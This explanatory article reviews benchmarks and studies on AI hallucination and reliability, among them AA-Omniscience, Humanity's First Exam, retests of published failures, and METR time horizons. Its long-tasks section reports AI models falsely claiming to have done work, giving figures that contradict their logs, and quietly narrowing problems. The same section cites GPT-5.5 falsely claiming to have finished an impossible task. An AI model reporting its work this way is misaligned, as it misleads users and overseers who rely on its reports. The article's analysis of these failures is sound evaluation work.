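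Feedback seems to help people stay alert. PsyPost describes an experiment with 450 people in which half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The share of faulty AI advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Money alone probably didn't cause the increase, since The Next Web reports that payments barely helped in the other experiment. Workplaces often lack such feedback. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

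## Are reasoning models becoming more reliable?

Language models still hallucinate, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that they no longer do, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. There is a serious argument, however, that his claim will come true as models improve. A model that has more factual knowledge has fewer gaps to fill with inventions. One that reasons better makes fewer faulty steps and is more likely to detect that a question rests on a mistake. It may also be better at checking its own answers, since checking a solution takes many of the same skills as finding one. On this view, hallucination doesn't need a separate solution, because each generation of models will hallucinate less.

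In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes a case that fits this view. For about a year, a Stanford mathematics professor asked Brown to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model, and each time the professor found the answer wrong. The model that OpenAI entered in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad couldn't solve the problem either, but it replied that it couldn't. It also replied "no answer" to the hardest problem in that olympiad.

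This evidence covers one problem and comes from a company describing its own model. The same behaviour can also be seen as a weakness. Apple's researchers found that models such as o3 stopped early on hard puzzles, and counted this as a failure of reasoning. A Spanish team argued instead that the models had learned to stop when they were making no progress. Larger tests can show whether models have improved beyond individual examples, and several now cover models from late 2026.

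### Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including taxation, public policy and Python's data libraries. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the tested models answer from memory. Let $r$, $w$ and $n$ be the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and everything else (refusals and partly right answers) per 100 questions. The two main figures are then

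$$\text{net score} = r - w \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+n}$$

Because the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, it isn't the chance that a user receives a wrong answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 57%, and a net score of 20. It therefore got about 37 questions in 100 wrong and left 6 unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 43 questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was about 86%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives 85.53%. About 39% of the answers it gave were wrong.

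The same arithmetic works for any model with two published figures. These are some of the leading models over the past year, with the shares rounded:

| Model and date of the figures | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 |
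| Claude Fable 5.1, late 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |

Gemini 4 Carbon now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. In the first ranking, Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33 by April, and in September GPT-6 Astra had 44 and Fable 5.1 had 43.

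This is a large improvement in about a year. The test has not become easier, and the table probably understates the progress, because version 1.1, from October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping the questions that models had come to answer correctly almost every time. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions at the start and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the net score averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

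Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors than Opus 4.1 only because it knows much more. When it lacks an answer, it guesses more often. Of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 69% instead of declining to answer, compared with 48% for Opus 4.1. This fits the argument that models will outgrow the problem as they learn more, but wrong answers have fallen only from 31 to 22 per 100 questions.

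Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors. If a model with Carbon's accuracy guessed at the same rate as Opus 4.1, it would get about 20 questions in 100 wrong. Carbon gets about 5 wrong, so most of its advantage comes from declining to answer. It also declines selectively, since it gets about as many questions right as GPT-5.5 did, and random refusals would have reduced its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

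Which of the two is better depends on the cost of an error. Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right per 100 and 17 more wrong, so it comes out ahead only if a wrong answer costs less than about half a point. With an error penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would be the only model in the table above zero, because more than 90% of the answers it gives are right. (These are recalculated scores. Models told about such penalties might have answered differently.)

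In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When it didn't give a right answer, it almost always declined to answer rather than giving a wrong one. But a model of that size knows few obscure facts, and the easiest way to get such a low rate is to decline nearly every question. A model that gets 3 questions right and 1 wrong and declines 96 has a rate of 1 in 97, or about 1%, although a quarter of its answers are false. Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is below the top three, which means it gets under half of the questions right.

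The rate can also make a good model look bad. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than GLM-5.2 but gives fewer wrong answers.

Newer models don't always make fewer errors. GPT-5.5 came out about five months after Opus 4.1 led the ranking, but it gave more wrong answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.1. The two models at the bottom of the table are both recent, but one made more than four times as many errors as the other. How often a model abstains instead of guessing seems to depend at least as much on how its developer trained it as on when it came out.

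### Easy questions asked repeatedly

AA-Omniscience is difficult by design, and users may forgive errors on obscure points of tax law. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, by contrast covers questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front with no steam. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Others involve simple sums, everyday physics or following an instruction exactly.

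The researchers collected failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In May and June 2026, they put each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The question also had to be simple and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd for a model that can do research-level mathematics. They built 136 families of four related prompts, 544 in all, from the questions that passed.

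They then tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each solved every family at least some of the time. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and the related prompts, the best model solved 92.4% of the families and the five averaged 85.8%. The gap was much wider for the weakest models, one of which could solve nearly every family on some attempt but only 18.6% of them consistently.

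Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 98% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 92% of the time. The gap between 100% and 92.4% is therefore about what rare random errors would produce, and isn't evidence of a separate weakness in the best model. But 92.4% is the more useful figure for a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision, because 98% makes the model seem almost ready for that.

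The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of a panel of five models had got wrong at least once, so the exam contains more troublesome questions than ordinary use would. An error rate of 2% to 4% here doesn't mean that models get 2% to 4% of all easy questions wrong. The selection also slightly favours models outside the panel, because none of the questions were chosen for their mistakes. GPT-5.5, by contrast, may be tested on a question that was included only because it gave one wrong answer in four attempts.

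Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because many of the prompts contain one. But more reasoning helped considerably on text and symbols and far less on images, which suggests that the models do have difficulty with images. Reasoning probably helps less with images because the chain of thought starts from whatever the model took in from the picture. If the model missed a mug, counting carefully afterwards won't correct the total.

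Models are also less consistent when a user gives information bit by bit. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports on an experiment in which Philippe Laban and colleagues split tasks over several messages instead of putting everything in one prompt. Older models performed 39% worse, and models from GPT-5 onward 33% worse, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The simulated users were cooperative, and Laban suspects that losses would be larger with real people, who change their minds halfway through. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then pasting the summary into a new conversation.

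The improvement from 39% to 33% is small compared with the rise in AA-Omniscience scores. The tests cover different models and periods, so we can't conclude that one ability improves more slowly than the other. But the different results do show that a single benchmark can't measure reliability in general.

### Published failures, tested again

Many well-known claims about what language models get wrong come from tests on models that few people still use. Queen and Zou (2026) therefore retested 50 widely cited claims in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They ran each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original publication, and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding *expired* if the trend had fallen to 0.2 or below by 30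 September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, miscounting letters, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, giving way to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges favouring their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, poor random numbers |

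In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely cited invented works, but some other recent models still did.

This supports the view that models outgrow their errors. It also fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which predicts errors on rarely mentioned facts but not invented references. Rarely mentioned facts include those in niche subjects, where hallucination has become less common but has not disappeared.

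A finding can count as "expired" while the problem persists, though. If the original rate was 55%, the finding would count as expired at 11%, when about one reference in nine would still be invented. The label also describes a trend across the 20 models, so an effect can count as expired while remaining strong in some of them. In the experiment by Mobini and colleagues, which used a harder task than a short review, GPT-5.5 still gave some references with no plausible match, even at high reasoning effort.

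The results also call for caution because the prompts were public. The reference experiment had been online for about three years, and developers read the literature on their models' failures. They may have trained against those failures directly, or the prompts may have ended up in the training data. Either would improve results on old prompts more than on new ones. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics about six weeks after researchers described the problem. Such a quick change is consistent with developers targeting known failures, but doesn't prove it.

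Meanwhile, invented references in published research have become more common. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, led an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers that found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in early 2026 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a sharp rise among 111 million references from four large collections of papers.

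Both trends can happen at once, because the number of false references depends on how much people use models as well as how often the models are wrong. Suppose models write 1% of all references and half of those are false. If models later write 30% of all references and only 5% of those are false, the share of false references in the literature still triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Topaz adds that many authors don't use the newest models. Papers are also published 100 to 200 days after submission, so a paper from early 2026 may reflect a model from mid-2025.

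The absolute numbers are still low. Topaz's team marked 4,046 references as fabricated, about one in 24,000. They counted a reference only if its title was missing from four major databases. But review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rest, had a 57% higher rate than other papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Better models help only once people switch to them, and they don't remove errors already in print.

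### Long tasks and truthful reports

A model that works alone for hours has many more chances to make a mistake, and the user often sees only its final report. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested nine models from 2026 on this kind of work, according to Inc. Russia. Ten specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each model had to write a research paper on each problem, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit.

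Of the 135 papers, about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. Most often, the model described work it had not done. Some papers also gave figures that contradicted the model's logs, and in 21 cases the model narrowed the problem without disclosing it. These are false reports of what the model did, like o3's claim that it had run code on a laptop.

The newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers out of 15 without a violation, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 produced four, and its predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, produced none. More working time did not help. Astra's median was 1.3 hours per problem, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and produced no papers without a violation.

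However, the judge in this test was GPT-6 Astra itself. The researchers had it check each paper four times against strict criteria, but model judges' preference for their own text was one of the three effects that strengthened in Queen and Zou's retest. Human scientists agreed with Astra's verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. The test may therefore overstate Astra's lead over the other models. The high overall failure rate is harder to dismiss because a false claim about a run can be checked against a log, though the exact count could change with a different judge.

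A paper failed if it contained a single violation, which is a much stricter test than counting false statements. If a paper makes 50 independent claims about the work and each has a 98% chance of being true, only 36% of such papers will contain no false claims. The stricter test is appropriate for a reader who relies on the whole paper.

Other figures on truthful reporting are mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own monitoring of coding agents showed a similar pattern. At Anthropic, by contrast, Mythos 5.1's final reports contradicted its actions less often than Opus 4.6's did. The Apollo and Anthropic results aren't directly comparable, because Apollo's task was impossible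 and Anthropic's figures come from ordinary training tasks. But a newer version of a model can evidently report less truthfully than the one before it.

How much longer tasks reduce reliability is the subject of a well-known measurement by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and fitted a curve to the models' success rates. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it an even chance. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, this was about an hour. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. In the fitted curve, the odds of success depend on the task length $t$ and the 50% horizon $h$:

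$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and an hour is four times 15 minutes, so $b$ is about 1. The odds of success then equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to 1, which would limit this model to tasks of about 36 seconds.

Today's models can complete much longer tasks, but the shape of the curve explains how they can still be unreliable. Optimists also have a good argument based on that shape. If it stays the same, each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on a task of any fixed length. The chance of success on an hour-long task would rise from 50% to 99.9% after about ten doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had grown at nearly the same pace as the 50% horizon, which supports the assumption of a constant shape as far as the data go.

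The figures for 99% and above are extrapolations and could be far off. At such rates, a handful of badly specified tasks would determine the result, and a model may have particular gaps that no increase in general ability closes. The curve also measures only success, so a time horizon doesn't distinguish between models that succeed equally often but differ in how honestly they report failure. A model that fails one task in five and reports each failure is much more useful than one that fails as often but claims success every time.

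### Which parts of reliability the tests measure

Each of these tests covers some of the properties that separate reliability from a low error rate.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers separately from abstentions; public against private questions | Consistency under rewording, harm |
| Humanity's First Exam | Consistency over repeated runs and related prompts | Warnings, harm, change over time |
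| Queen and Zou's retest | Change over time on the same prompts | How models do on prompts that were never public |
| Carnegie Mellon test | Truthful reports on long tasks | An independent judge, repeated runs on the same problem |
| METR's horizons | Success rates at different task lengths | Whether the model reports its failures |

The best evidence that reasoning models are becoming more reliable, and not just making fewer errors, is Gemini 4 Carbon's result on AA-Omniscience. The model declined many questions, and about 7 in every 100 answers it gave were wrong. However, the result gives the error rate at only one level of coverage, the share of questions answered. A user who needs an error rate of 1% can't tell from it whether withholding more answers would achieve that, or how many right answers would be lost.

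None of the headline results weights errors by the harm they do. The tests are also too small to measure very rare failures on easy tasks reliably. In Humanity's First Exam, the four prompts in each family resemble each other, so the number of independent trials is closer to 136 than to 544. A model with a perfect score could still fail on about 2% of such families.

AA-Omniscience also counts a wrong answer the same way whether or not the model hedged it. Some of Carbon's remaining errors may carry a warning that a user could act on, and others may read exactly like its right answers. The published figures don't show how many errors are in each group, so readers can't tell whether somebody would have to check all 100 answers to find the seven that are wrong.
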